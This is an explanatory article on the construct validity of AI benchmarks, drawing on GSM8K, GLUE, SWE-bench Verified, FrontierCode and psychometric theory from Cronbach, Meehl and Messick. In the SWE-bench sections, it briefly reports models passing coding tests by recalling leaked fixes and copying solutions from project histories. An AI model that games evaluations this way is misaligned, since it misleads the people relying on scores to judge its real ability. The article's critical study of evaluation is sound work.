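# Construct validity of AI benchmarks: what a test score shows about the capacity it was meant to measure

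## Benchmarks, capacities and the step between them

A benchmark in artificial intelligence research is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A developer runs a system on the tasks, counts the answers that match the key and publishes a number, usually a percentage. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. They care about its score on a particular set of problems only as evidence of that ability.

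A capacity, often called a "capability", is what a system can do in general, beyond the items it was tested on. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a capacity. The term comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed it in the 1950s for traits that nobody can observe directly. AI researchers have borrowed it because they also have to infer what they can't observe. They can see a system's answers, but they have to infer any reasoning ability from them.

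### One benchmark taken apart

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems at primary or middle school level, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts that every benchmark has: a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score.

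The benchmark is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning" by having a model read short word problems, about cookies or cows for example, and answer each with a number. Freelance contractors wrote the problems, and other contractors solved them again to check the answers. In a final check on a smaller subset, the contractors still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems.

The metric is exact match, so an answer is correct only if its final number equals the number in the key. Nobody grades the working, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Answers are scored against the key even when the key is wrong. In one of the three example problems in their paper, six people at a party have 36 cans of soda. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which leaves 14 cans. The printed solution adds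 a stray 3 to the cans drunk and arrives at 11, so a system that answered 14 would lose the point. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took 300 GSM8K items and checked by hand those where at least one leading model had missed the keyed answer. They removed 26 items as badly written, including a problem that has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second.

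When OpenAI, where Cobbe and colleagues worked, announced GSM8K, it reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60% on a test from the dataset and that its own system had scored 55% on the same problems. It presented the result as progress on "commonsense multistep reasoning", a much broader claim than progress on a thousand word problems. The system combined a language model that generated 100 candidate solutions to each problem, a second model that picked the most promising one, and a calculator that did the arithmetic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, later ran GSM8K without the calculator, so two GSM8K scores can come from rather different tests. By January 2025, leading models answered about 95% of the items correctly, and some developers had stopped reporting the score.

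*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines a construct as an unobservable theoretical attribute that a test is intended to measure. "Multi-step mathematical reasoning" is one example. Operationalisation is the choice of concrete tasks and a scoring rule to represent a construct. The result is a proxy test, whose tasks stand in for the capacity but are not themselves instances of its use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts this with measuring length by ruler, which needs no such steps because length has an agreed unit. Following Wallach and colleagues, it describes four stages: a vague background concept, a systematised concept with a stated definition, the measuring instrument, and the measurements. For GSM8K, the background concept is reasoning in all its everyday senses, and the systematised concept is something like "working out a quantity from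 a verbal description in several elementary steps". The instrument is the test items together with the prompt and the exact-match rule, and the measurement is 55%.

Most of the narrowing happens between the background concept and the systematised one, before anyone has written a test item. Even the narrower concept combines several skills. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the problems partly to interpreting the question and partly to reasoning through the steps. A wrong answer could come from a failure at either, or from bad arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each skill contributes.

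### Repeatable and still wrong

Reliability, in the theory of testing, is the extent to which a measurement comes out the same when somebody repeats it under the same conditions. The classical treatment splits an observed score X into a stable part T and a random error E, so that X = T + E, and defines reliability as the share of the variation between test-takers that the stable part accounts for:

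$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

A reliability of 1 means that chance plays no role in the score. Textbooks often call T the "true score", which is misleading because T is only the part of the score that repeats, and nothing in the formula ties it to the construct.

A test can be perfectly reliable without measuring the capacity it was meant to measure. Suppose ten simple programs store different amounts of the multiplication table, from a tenth of the products up to all of them, in increments of a tenth. The test covers every product in the table, and a program looks up the answer if it has it and prints a zero if it does not. The scores run from 10% to 100% and are identical on every run, so E is always zero and the reliability is exactly 1. The scores correctly measure how much of the table each program has stored. Reading them as a measure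 of multi-step reasoning would be a mistake, since none of the programs can carry out even one reasoning step, and repeating the test would not expose that mistake.

The programs and the test are the same under both readings, so the fault in the second lies in what the reader concludes. Theorists dispute whether validity belongs to the test or to the interpretation of its scores. A test does need some reliability before its validity is worth examining, because scores that vary at random from run to run cannot track the construct.

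Vendrow and colleagues use "reliability" in another sense. They call a model reliable on a kind of task if it always or nearly always answers well-posed questions of that kind correctly. A benchmark with high psychometric reliability can show on every run that a model is unreliable in this sense.

### From these items to items like them

Suppose a model has answered 950 of 1,000 test problems correctly. Nobody is interested in those 1,000 problems for their own sake, so the least ambitious inference is to other problems of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what this inference requires. Write f for the model, x for a problem, y for the keyed answer and ℓ for the scoring rule, which under exact match is 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. The empirical error is the average over the n items in the test:

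$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here it is 50/1,000, or 5%. The expected error is the average over the whole population of items from which the test items came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody has the whole population. The empirical error is a good estimate of it under three conditions.

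The test data must be independent of the model, so developers may not train on the test items. Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in the training data, violates this requirement even when it is unintentional.

The items must also be independent draws from the same distribution, so that they represent the population. This condition determines which population "such items" refers to, and that population is often narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. For GSM8K it is, at best, the problems that these contractors would have written if they had continued under the same instructions, some of them starting from seed questions generated by GPT-3, and not school mathematics as a whole. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American contest that forbids calculators. Its problem writers therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score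 on AIME problems is a poor guide to how a model would do with larger numbers.

There must also be enough items. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a score of 95% on 1,000 items, this is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the expected accuracy is the observed score plus or minus roughly 1.4 points. With 100 items, the margin would be over 4 points.

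If the three conditions hold, inferring about 5% on the population from 5% on the test is ordinary statistics, of the kind pollsters use. The inference requires no theory of reasoning and would work equally well for nonsense items with an answer key. It therefore supports conclusions only about the population. A million more items from the same contractors would shrink the margin of error to almost nothing, but would not show whether the contractors' problems are a good stand-in for mathematical reasoning.

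Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of every further inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M on a set of models F, together with additional assumptions A, imply the inference I. For the claim about reasoning, A would have to include the assumptions that word problems cover enough of what "reasoning" means, that reading skill does not explain the differences between models, and that a model that does well on this test would also do well on other reasonable tests of reasoning. Researchers can gather evidence for these claims about the construct, but sampling theory does not supply it, and in that sense every inference beyond the population of items is interpretation.

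### A ladder of claims

The same 950 correct answers can stand behind four claims of increasing strength.

1. Score on these items: the model gave the keyed answer to 950 of these 1,000 problems.
2. Performance on such items: it would answer about 95% of further problems from the same source correctly.
3. The capacity in general: it can reason mathematically in several steps, whatever the wording, the numbers or the setting.
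4. Understanding: it grasps what the quantities in a problem are and how they depend on one another, and it reaches its answers by way of that grasp.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. A model that had memorised the answer key would get the score but fail on new problems. A model that does well on new problems from the same contractors may still do worse when someone changes the names or rephrases the question; Kearns cites several studies in which such trivial edits shifted scores sharply. And a system might solve all kinds of multi-step problems by a procedure that few people would call understanding, though philosophers dispute whether this is possible.

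In practice, writers move between these claims without saying so. Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K point by point and judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They ask for greater clarity where interpretations extend from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Both judgments seem right, since the argument for the broader interpretation is mostly missing.

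### Samples and signs

The further a test's task is from the capacity it is meant to measure, the more argument is needed to support a claim about that capacity from the score. Industrial psychologists faced this problem when they chose tests for hiring. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, takes up a distinction that Wernimont and Campbell drew in 1968 between tests as "signs", or indicators of a disposition, and tests as samples of the behaviour itself. For a mechanic, repairing a gearbox under standard conditions is a sample of the job, while filling in a questionnaire on mechanical principles is a sign. Smith explains that samples are attractive because they require a smaller inference from test performance to job performance.

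A test that closely resembles a job does not always predict performance in it. Smith describes a study of maintenance mechanics by Campion in which practical tasks correlated with supervisors' ratings, while written tests showed no significant correlation. But in Inskeep's study of sewing-machine operators, which Smith also describes, the test tasks closely resembled the operators' daily work and the scores had practically no correlation with their piece-rate earnings. Ability tests can also predict performance about as well as work samples do. In one pooled analysis that Smith cites, for selection by current job performance, work samples had an average correlation of 0.54 with performance and a composite of ability tests had 0.53.

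The distinction between a benchmark and the capacity it is meant to measure matters most where AI systems have begun to do the actual work. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved a well-known open problem in quantum computing. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It states that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies appreciably, then at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d) on that value, however many variables there are. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that it limits the advantage of quantum computers on yes-or-no questions. On most inputs,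 a quantum computer can have at most a polynomial advantage over a classical one in the number of times it must consult the input. An earlier attempt at a proof, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong. The new proof comes with a complete formalisation in Lean, a program that checks every inference mechanically.

When an AI system proves an open conjecture, it is doing mathematical research, and the result does not depend on an answer key that might contain errors. The claim "this system can prove an open conjecture" follows from the proof with no further assumptions. A set of exam questions is a proxy for that activity, so a high score would need a good deal of supporting argument to justify the same claim. The advantage of the exam is that it can provide a success rate. The conjecture was not drawn at random from the field's open problems, so one proof does not show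 how often the system would succeed on others.

Whether a task is a sample or a sign depends on the claim. GSM8K problems are samples of solving grade-school word problems and signs of mathematical reasoning. The proof is a sample of proving theorems, but if the claim is that the system understands mathematics, it is a sign, like the exam score. Lean certifies that each line follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't show how the system found them. A vast search through dead ends could produce the same file as an insight into why some variable has to matter. The proof is still a stronger sign than the exam score, because the system could have copied answers to a published exam from its training data, but not a proof that nobody had found before.

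## How a proxy test comes apart from the capacity it stands for

The stable part of a score, T in the formula for reliability, has two components:

$$T = C + I$$

C is the part of a score that comes from the construct, and I is the part that comes from anything else that stays the same from run to run, such as a model's skill at producing the required answer format. Construct-irrelevant variance is the variation in scores between test-takers that comes from I. Construct underrepresentation is a fault in C, which reflects only part of the construct because the test calls on only that part.

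Irrelevant variance can be detected from the scores. For example, if the answer format matters, changing it will change the scores. But no score depends on a skill the test leaves out, so the only way to notice the omission is to compare the items with a definition of the construct.

### Untested skills

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English-language tasks that became a standard test for language models after 2018. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender et al., 2021), GLUE's creators collected 30 task proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and dropped those with licensing problems, complex formats or too little room for improvement. The final set had two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. It had nothing on pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their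 literal words, and did not properly cover negation. A system could therefore score well on GLUE and still fail to recognize that "can you open the window?" is a request.

Gaps of this kind are hard to find by hand because benchmark collections now hold tens of thousands of items. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding them. A user describes a use case, a language model writes sample test questions for it, and the tool retrieves the most similar items from about 70,000 in more than 20 benchmark suites. In a search for items on writing Python functions, an AI judge rated 87% of the results relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A high "programming" score on these suites is therefore mostly evidence about a few languages. The percentages are rough, since the judge's ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with those of human annotators.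 But a plain keyword search gave the same pattern, which suggests that the gap is in the benchmarks, not the tool.

### Skills the test was not about

Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require structured output such as JSON, a data format with strict punctuation. A model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket gets no credit for its answer. Complicated instructions have a similar effect. They lower weaker models' scores disproportionately, which distorts comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Bean and colleagues recommend testing these skills separately and allowing retries, which shows how many failures come from formatting.

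Diddee and colleagues tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism and then on items about the same religion from other benchmarks. Some of the top models on the multiple-choice questions ranked near the bottom on prompts they had to complete. Diddee and colleagues attribute the reversal to the change in format and scoring. Content may also have contributed, since one of the completion items is about how to study ancient Hinduism and requires little knowledge of the religion itself.

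Background knowledge is harder to classify. Raji and colleagues object that GLUE mixes command of a language, which carries over from one text to another, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. Whether world knowledge is irrelevant depends on the construct. It is part of "language understanding" in the everyday sense, but it would contaminate a measure of grammar and logical words. Tests made for people have the same problem. For example, vocabulary can affect scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose a word for the expression in a photographed pair of eyes. Without a definition of the construct, nobody can say which part of a score reflects it and which part is irrelevant to it.

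### Can any dataset stand for a general ability?

Raji and colleagues go further and argue that no dataset can measure a general ability. Their paper's title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms with names like "The Carrot Room" and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

People have made broad claims about what benchmarks cover and what results on them show. GLUE was presented as a test of general-purpose language understanding, and Fei-Fei Li described ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". In 2021 Microsoft called a result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, a milestone "toward general AI".

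The next premise is that a valid test of a general ability needs tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability. GLUE's tasks came instead from a survey of colleagues. ImageNet's categories, which range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", came almost unchanged from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for other purposes.

The third premise is that every dataset reflects a particular time, place and point of view. One analysis of the 2011 version of ImageNet found that 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi would have turned up quite different pictures of weddings and spices.

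"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that enlarging a dataset does not turn a benchmark into a test of general ability, because no dataset can cover everything such an ability includes. The paper recommends that benchmarks test concrete tasks with a stated scope and context. To study broader abilities, it recommends other methods, such as systematic test suites, error analysis and experiments that remove one component of a system at a time.

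Every test is a finite sample, and a finite sample can represent a much larger domain, so a benchmark's finite size does not show that it is unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues, whose co-authors include Raji, treat benchmark items as this kind of sample. On this view, the problem with GLUE is its unspecified domain rather than its size. It sampled something like the language tasks that researchers found interesting in 2018 and could license, but nobody specified the domain it was supposed to sample, so nobody can check whether the sample is representative.

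Raji and colleagues could answer that a domain like "language understanding" cannot be specified, because world knowledge has no clear boundary. That seems right for the phrase alone, but a broad domain can still be specified. For example, a survey could sample "the written tasks that office workers in Britain do in a year, weighted by the hours they spend on them". The argument therefore holds against the many benchmarks that claim to measure an ability without naming a domain, but it does not rule out broad domains. Raji and colleagues also argue that success on GLUE's tasks is no evidence that a system understands language in a sense that linguists would recognise, and better sampling would not answer that objection.

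### How a sound proxy decays

A test that starts with good coverage and little irrelevant variance can still lose its validity because developers see the scores and respond to them.

Contamination is the most direct way for a test score to stop reflecting the capacity it was meant to measure, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite a study in which models did significantly worse on newly written questions than on similar ones from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Contamination probably explains the drop, though a new set can also turn out slightly harder.

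Repeated tuning against the same test inflates scores even when no test items leak into the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and publishes the one that does best on a test of 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4% on average, although no variant is better than another. Real variants resemble one another, so the gain is smaller, but a whole field repeats this selection for years and keeps the methods that happen to suit the test. Bean and colleagues regard the result as contamination in effect.

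The third process is selection for the score itself. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023, Yohan John and colleagues called the general pattern "proxy failure" and gave examples from schools to peacocks' tails. They argued that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, there is pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal, though the failure is often only partial.

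The split of T into C and I shows two ways in which this happens. One needs no change in the models. Whoever picks the highest score picks high I along with high C. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of C for a model with score T is

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid T] = \mu_C + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(C)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}\,(T - \mu_T)$$

where the μs are averages over all models. When C accounts for half of the variance in T, a model two standard deviations above average in score is on average only about 1.4 standard deviations above average in C. The other way involves effort. Developers work on whatever raises T most cheaply, and if that is I, the share of the variance that C explains shrinks over time and old evidence of validity no longer applies.

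Raji and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. They also describe a subtler case, in which chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on deep searches through possible moves and neglect other problems and approaches. But working towards a score can also improve the capacity being tested, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that modern deep learning would not have been possible without ImageNet.

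### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, had all of these faults. Each problem comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A script then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, along with others that should pass both before and after. The model is not given these tests, and its change must pass all of them.

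OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then keeping 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems had errors. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI changed its view of SWE-bench Verified after an audit. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported on 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138.

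In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that were not in the issue. For example, the tests for an issue about making a tool read Python's type hints import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Guessing an arbitrary name is not part of programming skill, so the resulting differences in scores are irrelevant variance. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the issue didn't describe. One issue describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer fixed them together.

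The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI also found that the answers had leaked. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns to see what they could recall. All three reproduced original fixes or the wording of issues for some problems, and Gemini did so from an identification number alone. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) had already reported that leading models could name the faulty file from the issue text alone in up to 76% of cases, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. General familiarity with popular software might explain part of that difference, but it does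 not explain how models could recall a fix line by line.

Leaks and bad tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Passing such a problem is better evidence that a model was exposed to the project's later history than that it is skilled, because a competent programmer who had never seen that history would fail.

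The tests also passed bad work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the models' scores on the automated tests were about 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

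Some of the rejected changes in METR's study were in poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the benchmark's tests, found that one in five "solved" problems had a wrong solution. Tests that miss such faults underrepresent the construct. METR's study covers only three of the 12 projects and models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had one attempt, without the feedback that human contributors usually get, so the study shows how far the score overstated the usefulness of the code as submitted. METR does not claim that the models could not have done better.

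METR found less evidence than OpenAI that tests reject good work, but the two results may not conflict. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. They were judging particular changes, most of which may simply have been wrong, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. OpenAI had also selected problems that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. With only 27 issues, METR's figure is compatible with a much higher rate.

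### Would a maintainer merge it?

OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests accept incomplete fixes or because it knew the answers. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

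Other developers changed what counts as a pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented 150 tasks on which a model's change passes only if a maintainer would merge it. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. They turned their judgment into grading criteria. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker; otherwise, it gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check behaviour, a script checks that the change stays within scope, and a language model grades readability and style. Any tests that the evaluated model wrote must fail when the grader runs them on the old, faulty code.

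One task is to write a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same today, so the change would pass a test of behaviour. But a later edit to the function would split the message in two, so a blocker rejects the change.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, added criteria for thoroughness, such as repairing the same bug in neighbouring code that the request does not mention. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at its launch, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A wider spread, which Cognition presents as an advantage, can come from I as easily as from C.

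FrontierCode covers more of what programmers mean by good work than SWE-bench Verified did, but it also adds new sources of irrelevant variance. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of changes that their own projects had accepted, so whether a change is judged mergeable depends partly on which maintainer reviews it. The language model that grades style may be biased toward certain styles. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the field it is measuring, because it sells a coding agent, Devin. Epoch AI labels its entry on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, "Not enough info".

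### How common the weaknesses are

Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark papers deal with validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in their titles or abstracts. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose 445 and answered a list of questions about each.

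The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles define the phenomenon they measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Some 53.4% of the articles give some evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% rely at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are at hand.

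These figures cover only what authors report. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of it, and the evidence counted towards the 53.4% could be as weak as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. The review also weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as Cognition's FrontierCode.

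Some of the figures are also less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and Bean and colleagues report their agreement as a kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate. The reviewers agreed on whether an article defines its phenomenon in only 53.7% of cases. For a yes-or-no question, kappa is twice the rate of agreement minus one, which gives 0.07, barely above chance. Kappa was 0.32 for whether a definition is contested and 0.31 for whether an article offers evidence of validity. The paper's appendix also counts 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would put the contested share slightly above half. The data are only precise enough to show that most articles define their phenomenon, about half of the definitions are contested, and about half of the articles offer some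 evidence of validity.

Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from the review:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, such as formatting.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and check their quality.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
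5. Test for contamination and keep some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Justify each step from the definition through the task and the metric to the claim.

They do not expect every benchmark to satisfy the whole list, and they ask authors to explain what they skip. SWE-bench Verified shows why checking items once, before release, is not enough. Three engineers had approved every problem in it, and OpenAI found the faults only when it re-examined the problems that a strong model kept failing. Statistical audits of item-level answers can help find faulty problems, but someone still has to read the failures. This reading has to continue as models improve, because they solve the sound problems and the faulty ones make up a growing share of those left unsolved.

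## Three accounts of what makes a measurement valid

Bean and colleagues want benchmark authors to justify every step from a definition to a claim, but psychologists have never agreed on what such a justification has to establish. Shepard (2016) describes a century of disagreement about validity in *Evaluating test validity*, but also substantial progress. Suppose a language model answers 180 of the 200 items on a reasoning test correctly. Whether its 90% score measures reasoning depends on the model, the test, and what counts as a measurement.

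### Defining the construct by the test

Operationalism, which the American physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927, defines reasoning as whatever the test measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes the central statement of this view, that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, every test is perfectly valid for its own construct, because the score defines that construct. In the formula for reliability, the construct is T, the part of the score that repeats.

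The drawback is that a score supports no claim beyond its own test. If the same model gets 60% on a second reasoning test, the two results do not conflict, because each test defines its own construct. For the same reason, the 90% gives no reason to expect any particular score on the second test. A strict operationalist would have to treat even a reworded prompt as a new operation, and so as a new construct.

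Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss a milder version of this view from Spiker and McCandless, who wanted to replace validation with a list of how well each test predicts other things. Two tests with the same predictions would count as one. Cronbach and Meehl reply that treating them as one is accurate only if the tests correlate so highly that neither has any reliable variance of its own. They add that people who use tests need predictions about situations nobody has tried. A psychologist can use a test to predict how much students' palms will sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, without mentioning anxiety. But a counsellor has to judge how a student will cope with something new, and for that it helps to know what the test measures. Anyone who chooses a language model by its benchmark score likewise has to judge how it will handle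 new tasks, so it helps to know what the benchmark measures.

### Meaning from a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl were writing about attributes such as anxiety, for which psychologists have no outside criterion they fully trust and no agreed set of behaviours to sample. They argued that such a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called the system of these laws a nomological network. The laws may be statistical, and they can connect observable quantities with one another, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with other constructs. Some of the laws must involve something observable, because otherwise no observation could count against the theory.

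Their worked example is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after bad exam news. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. So the researcher checks what else a theory of anxiety predicts. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. If X measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class and career goals, but it hardly does. Validating X means checking this whole pattern, and successful predictions are stronger evidence when they concern very different kinds of behaviour.

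The pattern of correlations can also put bounds on how much of a score comes from the construct. For example, a theory might hold that creativity is independent of knowledge. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, the two share 0.40² = 16% of their variance, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the creativity test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, at least 0.60² = 36% is relevant. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variance. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the test and the laboratory problem may share some irrelevant variance. AI researchers could do the same calculation with a reasoning benchmark and a test of stored facts if they committed to a theory on which reasoning is independent of stored knowledge.

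A network can become more trusted than the observations it started from. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the thermometer because it broadly agreed with touch and its readings were steadier and fitted simple laws. Nobody would now use touch to correct a thermometer. Binet's intelligence scale likewise won acceptance because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl write, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers thought him stupid, a psychologist would ask what had held back his schoolwork or misled the teachers.

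This takes a great deal of work. Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### An argument for an interpretation

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, shifted attention to what people do with scores. His *Validity* (1987) recognised construct validity as the only type and counted the consequences of testing among the grounds for it. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores, rather than as a property of the test itself.

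Messick also counts a test's harmful consequences as evidence against its validity, but only when they come from a flaw in the test. For example, needlessly wordy questions might keep poor readers out of a science course. This harm comes from irrelevant variance, in this case differences in reading skill, so it is evidence against interpreting the scores as a measure of science knowledge. If a sound test shows a real difference in knowledge between two groups, he regards any harm that follows as a problem for social policy.

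The American professional standards for testing adopted much of this view. As Shepard reports, they define validity as how well theory and evidence justify reading a test's scores in a particular way for a particular purpose. Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down each inference between the answers and the intended conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then checks whether the chain is complete and the assumptions are plausible.

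Freiesleben and Zezulka bring this procedure to benchmarks. In their schema M(F) ∧ A → I, validation is the work of spelling out and checking A, and it has four steps:

1. State the intended inference, including the construct and how far the inference is to reach.
2. Specify the conditions that, together with the scores, make the inference logically valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
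4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Logical validity requires the conclusion to be true whenever the scores and the conditions are right, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must point to a stated condition that may be false. Freiesleben and Zezulka group the conditions into five kinds, which would apply to the reasoning test as follows.

| Kind of validity | What has to hold | What it lets the tester infer |
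|---|---|---|
| Internal | The items are independent of the model, come from one population and are numerous enough | The model would get about 90% on further items from the same source |
| External | Results are stable across related tests, data and scoring rules | It would do about as well on other reasoning tests |
| Content | The problems, items and scoring rule represent the task as theory describes it | It does about that well at reasoning, so defined |
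| Consequential | The scoring rule reflects the costs and benefits of right and wrong answers in use, and the task fits the application | It is as useful in that application as its score suggests |
| Auxiliary | The models are diverse enough, and the data include everything relevant | The best score shows how well anything could do the task |

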